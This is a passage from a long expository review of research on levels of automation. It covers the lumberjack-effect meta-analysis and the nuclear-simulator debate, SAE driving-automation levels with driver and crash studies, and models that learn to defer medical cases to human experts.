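Ranks also omit the size of an effect. An experiment with two conditions can score only −1, 0 or 1, so an advantage of one second counts as much as one of a minute if both are significant. A real difference that a small experiment fails to detect counts as no difference. Onnasch and colleagues used ranks because few of the original papers reported effect sizes, and they acknowledged that the method might understate the trends.

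Their measure of situation awareness is also a problem because it included both direct tests, such as SAGAT, and errors, such as following wrong advice from the computer without noticing. Part of the evidence that automation harms awareness is therefore evidence that it harms performance.

### The boundary between analysing and choosing

Onnasch and colleagues' most useful suggestion for designers was that people become much more vulnerable to a failure once the computer chooses actions for them, because choosing an action keeps a person aware of the situation. They picked out six experiments in which one condition automated only the gathering or analysis of information and another also automated the choice of action. In these, the average tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for return-to-manual performance. In the airliner example, the proposing design chooses an action for the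 person, while the alerting design does not.

The −0.90 comes from only two of the six experiments, because the other four did not measure return-to-manual performance. The same three researchers in Berlin ran both, and two of them, Onnasch and Manzey, also worked on the meta-analysis. Without these two experiments, the overall average tau for return-to-manual performance falls from −0.34 to −0.17, and the same one-tailed test gives a p-value of about 0.14. A smaller problem is that the published values for the six experiments average 0.74, not 0.68.

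Even if the jump is real, it might come from the total amount of automation rather than from automating the choice of action. Systems that automate a later stage usually automate the earlier ones too, so designs beyond the boundary tend to have more automation overall. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would need something like the drafting design, in which the computer helps to choose a manoeuvre but the controller finds the conflict.

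Onnasch and colleagues used their results to question the rule that a medium degree of automation is best. They thought every increase in automation added some risk. They advised that people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions if taking over by hand is a serious concern.

Their doubt about the recipe is fair. But as they admitted, ranks cannot show the shape of a curve, so the claim that every step adds risk is also unproven. If the harm does jump when the computer starts choosing, the best design will often be a medium degree of automation that stops just before that point.

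### Licensed crews and a stuck valve

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students. Of the other four, one used military personnel who were new to the task, and three used experts: drone operators, airline pilots and air traffic controllers. Of these, only the experiment with controllers measured return-to-manual performance, and its tau was zero on every measure. Onnasch and colleagues reported that expertise did not alter the trade-off, but with only one relevant experiment they were unlikely to detect an effect. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later called the shortage of real operators in complex settings an obvious drawback.

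Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, looked for the effect in four older studies from the Halden Reactor Project, an international programme that tests control rooms in simulators. In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators helped when something failed. Process experts searched the recordings for moments when a crew had lost track of the plant and examined 17 probable cases closely. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent.

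It can also be hard to tell which condition in a study has more automation. In a 1998 study, experts had sorted six realistic scenarios into high and low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to check the sorting by counting how often and how long the plant's automatic devices were active, but they could justify almost any classification, depending on the formula. Researchers need to agree on this before they can test whether more automation does harm, and agreeing may be much harder in a working plant than in a laboratory task.

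The remaining two studies, both from 2002, avoided the problem by varying one system, a computer that guides operators through written procedures and can carry out some of the steps. In the first, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but did not change performance after failures, situation awareness or workload. This matches the lumberjack effect's benefit for routine work but not its harm to performance after failures. However, the reported statistics imply only six participants, and the slides describe them as mostly engineers in one place and as licensed operators in a summary table. They worked alone instead of in crews and did not have to use the system.

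Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, published the second in full. Eight licensed crews of three worked in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole plant, under four degrees of procedure automation, from manual to highly automated. Each crew worked through four versions of the same scenario:

1. The crew spent about half an hour testing the pressure relief system by opening and closing 16 pilot valves. One failed and left a relief valve stuck open. The remedy was to close a separate block valve.
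2. A disturbance, such as a leak or an electrical fault, made the plant use the relief system. The crew had to close the block valve quickly to prevent a sudden drop in temperature and a loss of coolant.
3. The reactor shut down automatically, which set off the relief system again and exposed the same fault.

More automation did not make the crews slower or worse at dealing with the fault, and it did not change their workload. Their measured situation awareness rose, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts that it would fall. However, the crews reported more trouble staying in the loop and poorer cooperation with the automation at higher degrees of automation.

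The size of the awareness result is uncertain. Jamieson and Skraaning said that automation explained 30 per cent of the variation in awareness, with a p-value of 0.05 in the 2018 slides and 0.01 in their later replies. The formula that reproduces their other two effect sizes gives about 11 per cent when applied to the test statistic on the slides.

### Whether it was a fair test

Wickens and colleagues objected that the experiment tested the wrong kind of failure. The lumberjack effect concerns automation that stops working or gives bad advice, but in this experiment a valve failed while the procedure system kept working as designed. They thought a more automated aid might even help a crew manage a fault in the plant.

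Skraaning and Jamieson, in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), replied that this definition of failure is too narrow, using three aviation incidents as evidence. They distinguished an isolated fault in the automation, such as a loss of power, from a systemic failure, in which the automation is intact but a bad sensor or another part of the system keeps it from working properly. They also included breakdowns between people and automation, such as a mode the operator does not know about. Mica Endsley, who otherwise sided with Wickens in a 2024 commentary, agreed with them that the stuck valve resembled many real automation failures.

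Both sides have a point, because the two kinds of failure put different demands on a person. If the controlling design orders the eastbound airliner to descend and the pilot does not comply, the computer cannot finish the job, but it can alert the controller. If the computer fails to detect the pair, the controller gets no alert. The stuck valve was more like the pilot who does not comply, because the procedure system could not move on to its next step, and the halt may have alerted the crew. The experiment is therefore decent evidence about faults in the plant but weak evidence about automation that fails silently, which is the case that worried Bainbridge most.

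The experiment also did not compare failures with normal operation. Wickens and colleagues pointed out that, according to the 2020 article itself, there was no measure of routine performance. Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 slides make this more confusing, because their summary table lists the crews' performance as routine performance and leaves the return-to-manual column blank.

To measure awareness, Jamieson and Skraaning had operators rate how important various readings had been, on a scale from 1 to 6, at the end of each scenario. They then scored whether each rating agreed with the judgement of process experts. Wickens and colleagues replied that an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Endsley added that by the end of a scenario people have had time to work out what happened, so the ratings may not reflect what they knew when it mattered.

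Jamieson and Skraaning answered that no awareness measure is well validated for process control, and that stopping a realistic simulation to ask questions disturbs the work. They had modelled their questionnaire ratings on an earlier eye-tracking method, which had correlated moderately with an established awareness test in two studies. But that correlation supports the eye tracking, not the questionnaire that replaced it. Their better argument was that the criticism was inconsistent, because Onnasch and colleagues had accepted a wide range of indirect awareness measures in the meta-analysis. Neither side's evidence on awareness is strong enough to settle much.

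**The crews' own opinions.** Wickens and colleagues thought the operators' complaints deserved more weight because the questions were directly about being out of the loop. Shayne Loft, a psychologist at the University of Western Australia, agreed that experts may sense that a surprise would overwhelm them even if their performance has not yet suffered. Jamieson and Skraaning suspected that the operators simply disliked unfamiliar automation. Such impressions can be wrong in either direction. In Willems and Truitt's air traffic experiment, controllers did not notice a loss of awareness that the tests detected. The complaints justify running a better test, but they do not show that the crews would have coped badly.

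By a standard calculation, a study of eight crews has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two conditions only if the average difference is at least about 1.2 times its standard deviation across crews. A smaller harm could easily go unnoticed. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning responded by adding data from two more scenarios, and again found no effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). They put the power of this larger analysis at 0.94, but power depends on the size of the effect to be detected, and their later summary of the analysis gave no size. Loft suggested Bayesian statistics, which can measure how strongly the data support "no effect" over a stated alternative. Jamieson and Skraaning worried that the results would depend too much on the analyst's prior beliefs.

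Endsley also doubted that the crews were surprised after the first scenario, since a relief valve stuck open in all four. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that even in later scenarios, crews varied widely in whether and when they thought of the block valve. That shows the task stayed difficult, but it doesn't show that the crews were still surprised, because they could have expected the fault without knowing how to fix it. Most of the research that supports the lumberjack effect has the same weakness. Loft noted that people often miss the first automation failure and then get better at detecting later ones, yet only a handful of studies, not including Loft's own, stage a single failure.

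Endsley drew her broadest argument from accidents. Of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation in Gawron's collection, she classed 58 per cent as cases of pilots being out of the loop or losing situation awareness. These cases show that experienced professionals can lose track of automated systems, but not that more automation makes this more likely. The collection leaves out all the flights on which pilots took over successfully and the accidents that automation prevented.

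She added that the lumberjack effect is a claim about probabilities, so a few experiments that fail to find it cannot refute it. That is true, but for the same reason a few accidents cannot confirm it. By the end of their exchange, the two sides disagreed less about the facts than their tone suggests. Wickens and colleagues called the evidence from complex simulations ambiguous and asked for more research. Jamieson and Skraaning said that realistic experiments had found no reliable pattern. They disagreed about what a designer should assume in the meantime.

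That choice depends on the consequences of being wrong. A designer who wrongly believes in the effect may pay for unnecessary training or give up some useful automation, but wrongly dismissing it may leave a crew unprepared for an emergency. For a reactor, it seems sensible to plan for the effect even though the evidence is incomplete. Jamieson and Skraaning have a reason to resist making this a general rule, though. They say that in twenty years of realistic simulator studies, human factors models had been of little use in predicting performance.

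### Newer tests, and one that nobody has run

Other research on complex control work has not settled the question either. Tao (2021) tested computerised emergency procedures for nuclear plants, a task close to the one in the Halden experiment. With highly automated procedures, operators performed well and had a lower mental workload, but their situation awareness fell. The lumberjack effect predicts this pattern for normal operation, but the fall in awareness contradicts the Halden result.

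Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, studied a complex control task in normal and disrupted conditions. In both, people found the work less demanding as automation increased, and their performance varied least at the highest level. Balfe et al. also thought that a middle level might bring much of the benefit at a lower cost. As with the stuck valve, though, coping with a disruption is different from coping with a failure of the automation.

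Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, staged automation failures in a task very like the example of the two airliners. They had 204 students control simulated air traffic for three half-hour sessions. For half of the students, the computer highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same height on converging paths, and the student decided which pairs would come too close. For the other half, the computer resolved conflicts by itself, sending one aircraft up 1,000 feet. These two setups are close to the alerting and controlling designs. In both groups, the computer missed six of the 30 conflicts without warning.

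Students with the highlighting system, who had been judging pairs of aircraft themselves, resolved the missed conflicts faster than students who had been watching a computer do it. With 102 people in each group, this is much firmer support for the lumberjack effect than any single experiment with a handful of participants. The experiment does not locate the boundary that Onnasch and colleagues proposed, because the more automated system both chose the manoeuvre and carried it out. It also cannot show whether highlighting itself harms performance, because no group worked by hand in the main sessions. Failures came every fifteen minutes on average, so the students had good reason to keep checking, as in the box experiment.

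Griffiths and colleagues also asked the students every three minutes to rate their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement with the task. When students reported more fatigue or a heavier workload than usual, they went on to resolve fewer of the missed conflicts. An adaptive system could use such ratings to decide when to change the division of work. Trust looks less useful for this purpose, because its effects differed between experiments. In the 2025 experiment, students resolved more of the missed conflicts when their trust was higher than usual, but in an earlier experiment by the same team, rising trust had made people slower to step in.

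The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2022) acknowledged that much of the basis for its human factors guidance comes from research in other fields, such as aviation and defence, and only a limited amount from experiments in a nuclear setting. Its commissioners had told staff to consider using simulators to help fill the gap.

A better experiment would give professional crews a long stretch of reliable automation and then one silent failure. It would be expensive because a failure can surprise a crew only once, so each design needs its own crews. Researchers would need 17 crews per design to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation between two designs. With three people in a crew, that is 102 licensed operators, and detecting a difference half as large would take nearly four times as many.

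## 2014 to 2026: levels of driving automation tested on the road

Drivers are easier to find for studies than licensed reactor crews, whose scarcity helps explain why the dispute over them has lasted so long. Many drivers now own a car that can steer itself while they supervise. Engineers classify such cars with J3016, a standard that SAE International, an engineering society, first issued in January 2014. Its six levels are probably better known to the public than any other scale of automation.

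### Six levels of driving

A car's level depends on who steers and controls the speed, who watches the road, who takes over when the automation cannot continue, and the conditions in which the system can operate. The names in the table come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over | Conditions |
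|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | – |
| 1. Driver assistance | Driver does one, car does the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2. Partial driving automation | Car | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3. Conditional driving automation | Car | Car | Driver, when the car asks | Limited |
| 4. High driving automation | Car | Car | Car | Limited |
| 5. Full driving automation | Car | Car | Car | Unlimited |

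Adaptive cruise control alone is level 1, and adding a system that keeps the car in its lane makes it level 2. Levels 4 and 5 differ only in the conditions in which the system can drive, so a level 4 taxi that stays inside its own city leaves people as little to do as a level 5 car would. The level applies to the feature in use, not to the vehicle, so a car at level 2 on a motorway can drop to level 0 when the driver switches the feature off.

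The ten-step scale of 1978 ranks systems by how much control the computer has over a decision, and J3016 can rank the same system very differently. Automatic emergency braking acts without the driver's approval, which would put it at about level 7 on the older scale. Under J3016, a car with no other automation is at level 0, because the braking lasts only a moment and the person is still the driver. A car that warns its driver about hazards but leaves all the driving to a person, which is roughly what Young and Stanton recommend, also counts as not automated under J3016.

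J3016 also assigns duties without measuring whether people perform them. A driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on is still the driver, but is neglecting that role. Manufacturers set a feature's level according to what they intend it to do. The standard does not identify any level as best.

### The driver's job at levels 2 and 3

On 23 March 2018, Walter Huang, an engineer at Apple, died after his Tesla hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California. The car had Autopilot, a level 2 system. Tesla denied responsibility, arguing that Huang knew Autopilot was imperfect and that the crash could have happened only if he was not paying attention.

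*Unsafe At Any Level*, an opinion article in *Communications of the ACM*, replies that researchers had predicted this kind of accident. At level 2 the car controls steering and speed while the driver mostly monitors, the arrangement Bainbridge criticised. The driver must also judge when the system is suitable, although its limits are often hidden, and take over at once when it isn't. The article compares this to joining a two-person team in which only your teammate has seen the instructions, you may have to finish the job without notice, and any failure is your fault.

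The article concludes that a court can hold a designer liable if scientists already knew of a systematic link between a type of accident and a precaution that the designer left out. This is persuasive, since Fitts and colleagues had warned about human monitoring in 1951 and Bainbridge in 1983.

A count of six fatal crashes of automated vehicles, five of them Teslas, doesn't show that level 2 is more dangerous than ordinary driving, because it doesn't include the miles driven or the crashes the systems prevented. Tesla has said that attentive drivers who use Autopilot properly are safer than drivers without it. That may be true, but the dispute is about inattentive drivers, whom the claim leaves out.

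J3016 also did not require anyone to build the car. The more serious complaint is that a manufacturer can make the driver responsible for watching the road just by intending the feature to be level 2, whether or not drivers can keep watching for an hour at a time. If many drivers cannot, the standard's list of intended roles is a poor guide to who is to blame.

Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Human-Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types*, listed the driver's duties at each level. Most of the team worked at the MIT AgeLab, and two members came from Consumer Reports. They count five duties in an ordinary car: controlling speed, steering, watching the surroundings, monitoring the vehicle and responding in an emergency. Level 2 removes the first two but adds monitoring the automation, responding to its messages and deciding when to use it, for a total of six. Level 3 leaves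 three duties, and level 4 leaves only the decision about when to use the system. The duties differ in size, so the count does not measure workload, but it does show that level 2 gives the driver new work as well as removing some.

Their deeper objection is that watching and steering are not separate tasks. People watch the road because they need to in order to steer, and much of that need disappears if the car steers. Level 3 poses a different problem, because the driver may stop watching but must still be ready to respond to a request to take over, and must also notice some failures elsewhere in the vehicle, possibly including a burst tyre.

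### Six levels or two words

Seppelt and colleagues suggested describing automation to the public with two words instead of six levels. "Driving" would cover any system designed for a driver in the driver's seat, and "riding" any system meant to work without one. In July 2018 they surveyed 292 people about the official terms and alternatives such as "supervised driving". The alternatives had mixed benefits. With either set of terms, people were best at telling the extremes apart, which led the researchers to suggest the two-word version. The surveys compared lists of six terms, so they support that version only indirectly.

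Calling what a person does at level 2 "driving" makes the most important point clear, which is that they must keep watching the road. The word fits level 3 less well, because the person may look away, though they must stay in the driver's seat.

SAE defends J3016 as a way to help people communicate clearly, and says that it "is not a specification and imposes no requirements". But Sheridan, who had helped to create the 1978 scale, wrote in 2018 that the driving categories were a key example of levels that do not suit their context. *Unsafe At Any Level* also points out that many US states allowed level 2 without formal regulation but nothing higher, so the categories did have practical consequences.

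The levels have been a useful vocabulary for researchers, though. In 2014 the German highway institute, SAE and the US regulator each had their own definitions. A review from that year grouped together all systems that both steered and controlled speed, whether or not the driver had to keep watching. A 2025 review could include level 2 and leave out level 3. The two reviews reached different conclusions about workload, probably partly because the first mixed different kinds of systems.

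The current edition of J3016 dates from April 2021. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) describes the edition's main changes as a clearer line between levels 3 and 4 and new terms for people who support a vehicle remotely. SAE and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) worked on the edition together and kept all six levels. They began another revision in August 2023. The catalogue entry for ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) marks the text as due for revision, a stage completed in October 2025, but the 2021 version was still current in September 2026.

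Regulators have begun to write the safety requirements that J3016 leaves out. China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026) reported that the first global technical regulation on automated driving systems was formally approved in June. In August, China released a mandatory national safety standard for these systems, according to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026).

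### What drivers do when the car steers

The review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (de Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014) pooled 37 studies with 1,049 participants. The table gives the averages. The workload scores come from the NASA-TLX or a similar questionnaire.

| Measure | Manual | Adaptive cruise control | Car steers and controls speed |
|---|---|---|---|
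| Workload, from 0 to 100 (32 studies) | 43.5 | 38.6 | 22.7 |
| Tasks completed on a screen in the car, with manual driving as 100 (12 studies) | 100 | 112 | 261 |

Cruise control changed drivers' behaviour little, because they still had to look at the road every few seconds to steer. When the car also steered, they spent more time on other activities. In one simulator study, they watched DVDs 32.5 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent with cruise control and 2.6 per cent in manual driving. On a test track, 8 of 30 people fell asleep, even though the researchers had told them that they might have to intervene if the steering failed.

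Situation awareness improved with automation in some cases and worsened in others. With automation on, drivers who had a reason to look for objects around them noticed more than manual drivers did, while drivers busy with something else noticed less. The effect of automation on safety depends on how drivers use the attention it frees.

In one simulator study, the automation failed and a warning sounded two seconds before a bend, and none of the five drivers kept the car on the road. In another, distracted drivers were warned five or seven seconds before they reached a stationary object, and they avoided it. With five seconds' warning, they were less likely to check their mirrors and more likely to brake than with seven. At 70 miles an hour a car covers about 220 metres in seven seconds, so a level 3 system has to detect situations it can't handle from far away.

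Loft's point that people get better after the first failure also applied to drivers. In a third simulator study, 16 of 44 drivers responded the first time the automation failed without a clear warning, and 36 responded the second time.

Almost all these studies used simulators, and the sessions averaged about an hour. Vasta and Biondi (2025) had better evidence in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, which covers 41 studies of level 2 with 1,482 participants. Nineteen of those studies took place on real roads. They expressed each difference from manual driving in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In the table, a positive number means the measure was higher with level 2 switched on.

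| Outcome | Average difference | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | −0.04 | −0.15 to 0.08 |
| Looking away from the road | 0.51 | 0.29 to 0.73 |
| Side activities, such as texting | 0.28 | 0.05 to 0.51 |
| Side activities, simulators only | 0.76 | 0.48 to 1.03 |
| Side activities, real roads only | 0.11 | −0.07 to 0.29 |

Workload barely changed, whereas de Winter and colleagues had found that it fell by almost half. Side tasks may explain some of this difference. Drivers rated manual driving as clearly harder (by 0.58) when they had a second task in both conditions, but there was no significant difference when they had none. Supervising a car may take about as much effort as driving it, although a supervisor can neglect the job for a while without anything happening.

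The result for gaze is the best supported, with no sign of publication bias and no significant difference between simulators and real roads. The result for side activities is much weaker, because it comes mainly from three groups of simulator drivers and Vasta and Biondi found signs of publication bias. The small effect on real roads might grow with use, because in two of the road studies, drivers experienced with level 2 gave more attention to side tasks when it was on.

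Looking away from the road does not always lead to a crash. American guidelines on distraction focus on single glances of more than two seconds, or more than twelve seconds in total for one task. An average difference of half a standard deviation could come from many harmless glances or from a few very long ones.

### Counting crashes

The best recent crash figures are for level 4. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's driverless taxis with human drivers in the same areas and years. All three researchers work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers.

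The researchers' main problem was that the reporting rules differ for automated vehicles and human drivers. Companies must tell the federal government about crashes involving automation, including very minor ones, while the records for human drivers cover only crashes that the police reported. The researchers therefore read the description of each driverless crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22 per cent of the crashes involving level 4 vehicles in the data definitely or possibly met that test.

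On this basis Waymo's crash rate was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers. Its taxis rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often and were rear-ended 40 per cent less often. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, over about 50 million driverless miles, and 4.06 for human drivers. With roughly 64 Waymo crashes, the margin of error from chance alone puts the true reduction between about 60 and 76 per cent.

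Deciding which crashes to count affects the result more than chance does. If 22 per cent were also the right share for Waymo's driverless cars, counting every reported crash would give about 5.8 per million miles, and the taxis would appear to crash more often than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues add that reading the crash descriptions by hand will not be feasible as the fleets grow.

The advantage also varied by city. It was 76 per cent in Phoenix and 71 per cent in Los Angeles but only 35 per cent in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). In Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles, its rate was slightly higher than the human one. A Chinese technology site's report, 快科技's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026), lists further cautions from the institute:

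- Waymo did not use freeways, where crashes are much rarer than on city streets, so the comparison depends on how analysts treat people's freeway miles.
- Half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with limits below 25 miles an hour, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. Slower crashes are usually milder.
- Nearly half of Waymo's miles were without passengers, which leaves fewer people in the car to be hurt.

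The last two points matter most for Waymo's own claims, which are about crash severity. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports one of them. The 95 per cent figure doesn't contradict the institute's 68 per cent, because it covers only serious crashes, but slow streets and empty cars could account for some of the difference. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that the insurers' association NAMIC wants data on insurance claims, including causes and repair costs, before insurers price automated miles differently.

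If applied strictly, Young and Stanton's rule that designers should wait for perfect reliability would have kept Waymo's taxis off the road, even though they crashed less often than human drivers. The taxis had a reportable crash about every 780,000 miles, compared with about every 250,000 miles for human drivers.

These figures do not apply to level 2, where the driver is part of the system and decides when to use it. Drivers probably switch it on mostly on motorways and in good weather, when crashes are rare anyway. Suppose manual drivers have one crash per million miles on motorways and four on city streets, and drive the same distance on each, for an average of 2.5. If a level 2 system used only on motorways raised the crash rate there by half, to 1.5, it would still look 40 per cent safer than manual driving overall.

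Cars with level 2 also tend to be newer and to have automatic emergency braking, so anyone who compares them with the average car will credit the steering system with safety gains that came from the brakes. Crashes are hard to classify too, because a driver may grab the wheel a second before impact. The car is then at level 0, and the crash will count as manual driving unless the reporting rules include crashes in which the system was on shortly before impact. A fair comparison would need the miles driven with the system on and off by the same people in the same cars, on the same kinds of road and in the same weather.

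## 2018 to 2026: models that learn which cases to hand to a person

A level 3 car drives itself until it meets a situation it cannot handle, then alerts the driver to take over. Organisations can divide other decisions similarly, though people usually have more than a few seconds to respond. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives the example of Facebook, where a program filters out posts that are easy to recognise as inappropriate and human moderators screen the rest.

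A designer using the Fitts list or a scale of levels would choose the same division of work for every post. With deferral, the choice is made separately for each post and depends on its content, whereas in most adaptive automation it depends on how busy the person is.

### Whose answer is more likely to be right

The simplest kind of deferral, which researchers have studied since 1970, uses only the model's confidence. The model answers if it is, say, at least 80 per cent sure, and otherwise passes the case to a person. In *Predict Responsibly*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2018, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) objected that this ignores the person who receives the case. Their example is a model that is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should answer even when it is unsure. But if the doctor knows some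 other illness very well, the model should pass on cases of that illness even when it is fairly sure.

Mozannar and Sontag proved that when all mistakes are equally bad, the ideal rule is to hand a case to the person if the person is at least as likely as the model to get it right.

| Mammogram | Model's chance of being right | Radiologist's chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| Clear image of ordinary tissue | 97% | 99% |
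| Scar from an operation described in the patient's records, which only the radiologist can read | 70% | 90% |
| Very dense tissue | 60% | 55% |

The next table adds up the chances of a mistake on the three images under different rules.

| Rule | Images the radiologist reads | Expected mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Model reads everything | None | 0.73 |
| Defer if the model is less than 80 per cent sure | Scar, dense tissue | 0.58 |
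| Radiologist reads everything | All three | 0.56 |
| Defer if the radiologist is more likely to be right | Ordinary tissue, scar | 0.51 |

The confidence rule does slightly worse here than using no model, because it sends the radiologist the image of dense tissue and leaves the ordinary image to the model. Madras and colleagues proved that the confidence rule can match the ideal rule if the person is equally reliable on every case, which few people are.

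They also wanted to make decisions fairer. If a doctor is biased against some group of patients, a less biased model should pass on fewer of that group's cases, so they added a penalty during training for differences in error rates between groups.

### When the person has limited time

If the radiologist can read only one of the three images, it should be the scar, where the radiologist's advantage is 20 percentage points. Expected mistakes then rise only from 0.51 to 0.53. Sending the dense tissue, the image the model is least sure about, would result in 0.78 expected mistakes, which is worse than leaving the radiologist out.

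Reading time matters too. If an ordinary image takes 20 seconds and a scar takes four minutes, the radiologist could read twelve ordinary images in the time one scar takes. Twelve gains of 2 points add up to 24, compared with 20 from the scar. With plenty of both kinds waiting, the radiologist would prevent more mistakes by reading the ordinary images.

A designer can build the limit into the rule by charging for each deferral. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) gives the cost of deferring a case as

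α × (1 if the person is wrong, 0 if right) + β,

where α is the cost of a mistake and β is the price of asking. If α is 1, the model should defer only when the person's advantage is at least β. At a price of 0.05, only the scar qualifies. The designer can raise the price until the deferred cases fit into the working day.

A fixed penalty for handing a case to a person doesn't account for hard cases arriving together, though. When ten arrive at once, the last one has to wait, so the penalty should probably rise with the length of the queue. Chu and Rouse's computer copilot used a similar principle in the 1970s, when it started helping only if enough events were waiting.

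### Learning the rule from past decisions

Nobody can read these percentages off an image, so the model has to learn them. The training data for each past case consists of the case itself, the person's answer and the correct answer. Mozannar and Sontag train a classifier, which gives an answer, together with a "rejector", which decides whether to pass the case on. The aim is to minimise

total mistakes = the model's mistakes on the cases it keeps + the person's mistakes on the cases it passes on.

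Minimising this count directly takes too much computation. Mozannar and Sontag instead treated "pass it on" as one more possible answer, so a model choosing between "cancer" and "healthy" produces three scores. Training raises the score for the correct answer and, if the person got the case right, the score for passing it on. They proved that with a flexible enough model and enough data, this method leads to the ideal rule.

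For the image with the scar, suppose the evidence available to the model makes "healthy" 70 per cent likely and "cancer" 30 per cent likely, while the radiologist is right 90 per cent of the time. The ideal scores are these three numbers divided by 1 + 0.9, which gives 0.37 for "healthy", 0.16 for "cancer" and 0.47 for deferring. Deferring has the highest score, so the model passes the image to the radiologist.

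Training the two parts together can produce a better pair than adding deferral to a finished model. Suppose the radiologist is 95 per cent accurate on one type of image, which makes up 60 per cent of the total, and only 60 per cent accurate on a second type, which makes up the rest. In both rows of the table, the radiologist reads the first type and the model reads the second.

| Model | Accuracy on the first type | Accuracy on the second type | Model alone | Model and radiologist |
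|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to do well on all images | 80% | 70% | 76% | 85% |
| Trained together with the deferral rule | 50% | 90% | 66% | 93% |

The second model doesn't have to learn to read the images it will hand to a person, so a hospital that compared the two models by their accuracy without that person would buy the wrong one. Mozannar and Sontag expect such gains to be largest when the model is small or data are scarce, because a large model with enough data could learn to read both types of image.

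The early experiments relied mostly on simulated decision-makers. Madras and colleagues had trouble getting records of real decisions, so they simulated people who were accurate, biased or inconsistent. Deferral made the combined decisions more accurate, fairer or both. Mozannar and Sontag used some human answers for classifying everyday pictures, but they simulated the experts who read chest X-rays.

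### When the person's record misleads

A hospital may have too few of a radiologist's past answers to determine when a model should defer to the radiologist. If a radiologist has read 30 images with a certain kind of scar and got 27 right, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their true accuracy runs from about 73 to 98 per cent. A model that is right 85 per cent of the time on such images could therefore be more or less accurate than the radiologist. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites a 2025 method for handling missing expert answers.

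Madras and colleagues suggested pooling the decisions of many people, since these tend to follow common patterns. But a rule trained on the average can be wrong for the person on duty. Suppose two radiologists share images of some kind equally. One is right on 95 per cent of them and the other on 75 per cent, while the model is right on 80 per cent. The radiologists average 85 per cent, so the rule defers to both. Deferring only to the first, and using the model for the second's share, would raise overall accuracy from 85 to 87.5 per cent. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) is among the recent work on experts who vary.

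The percentages also change over time. A new scanner may make the model less accurate but not the radiologist, or the other way round. Deferral makes this harder to notice because the hospital stops collecting the radiologist's answers on images the model handles. The hospital could send the radiologist a small random sample of those images, but this would use up some of the time saved.

The most awkward problem is that deferral changes the person's job. Madras and colleagues assume the decision-maker doesn't change, but the training records date from when the radiologist read every image. A radiologist who got 90 per cent of scars right when they were mixed with easy images might manage only 75 per cent after a day of only hard ones, which would cut the advantage over the model from 20 points to 5. The radiologist may also lose skill with ordinary images, as Bainbridge warned.

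The radiologist could also become more accurate if cancers are more common among the deferred images, since people tend to miss things they rarely see. A hospital would have to measure the radiologist's accuracy again after introducing the model, and then retrain the rule.

### Advising the person on every case

The model can show the person its answer on every case and leave the decision to them, instead of handing over only some cases. This takes more of the person's time, but it lets them combine two sets of evidence about the same case.

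Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give an example in which two opinions are much more informative than one. One patient in a thousand has a disease. A doctor and an AI each detect 70 per cent of the patients who have it and wrongly flag 1 per cent of those who don't. If only one of them gives an opinion, a flagged patient has a 6.5 per cent chance of having the disease, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both flag the patient and their mistakes are independent, the chance is 83 per cent. Deferral can't produce the higher figure, because only the doctor or the AI judges each patient.

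In practice, people often fail to get this benefit. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) reported a preregistered analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone.

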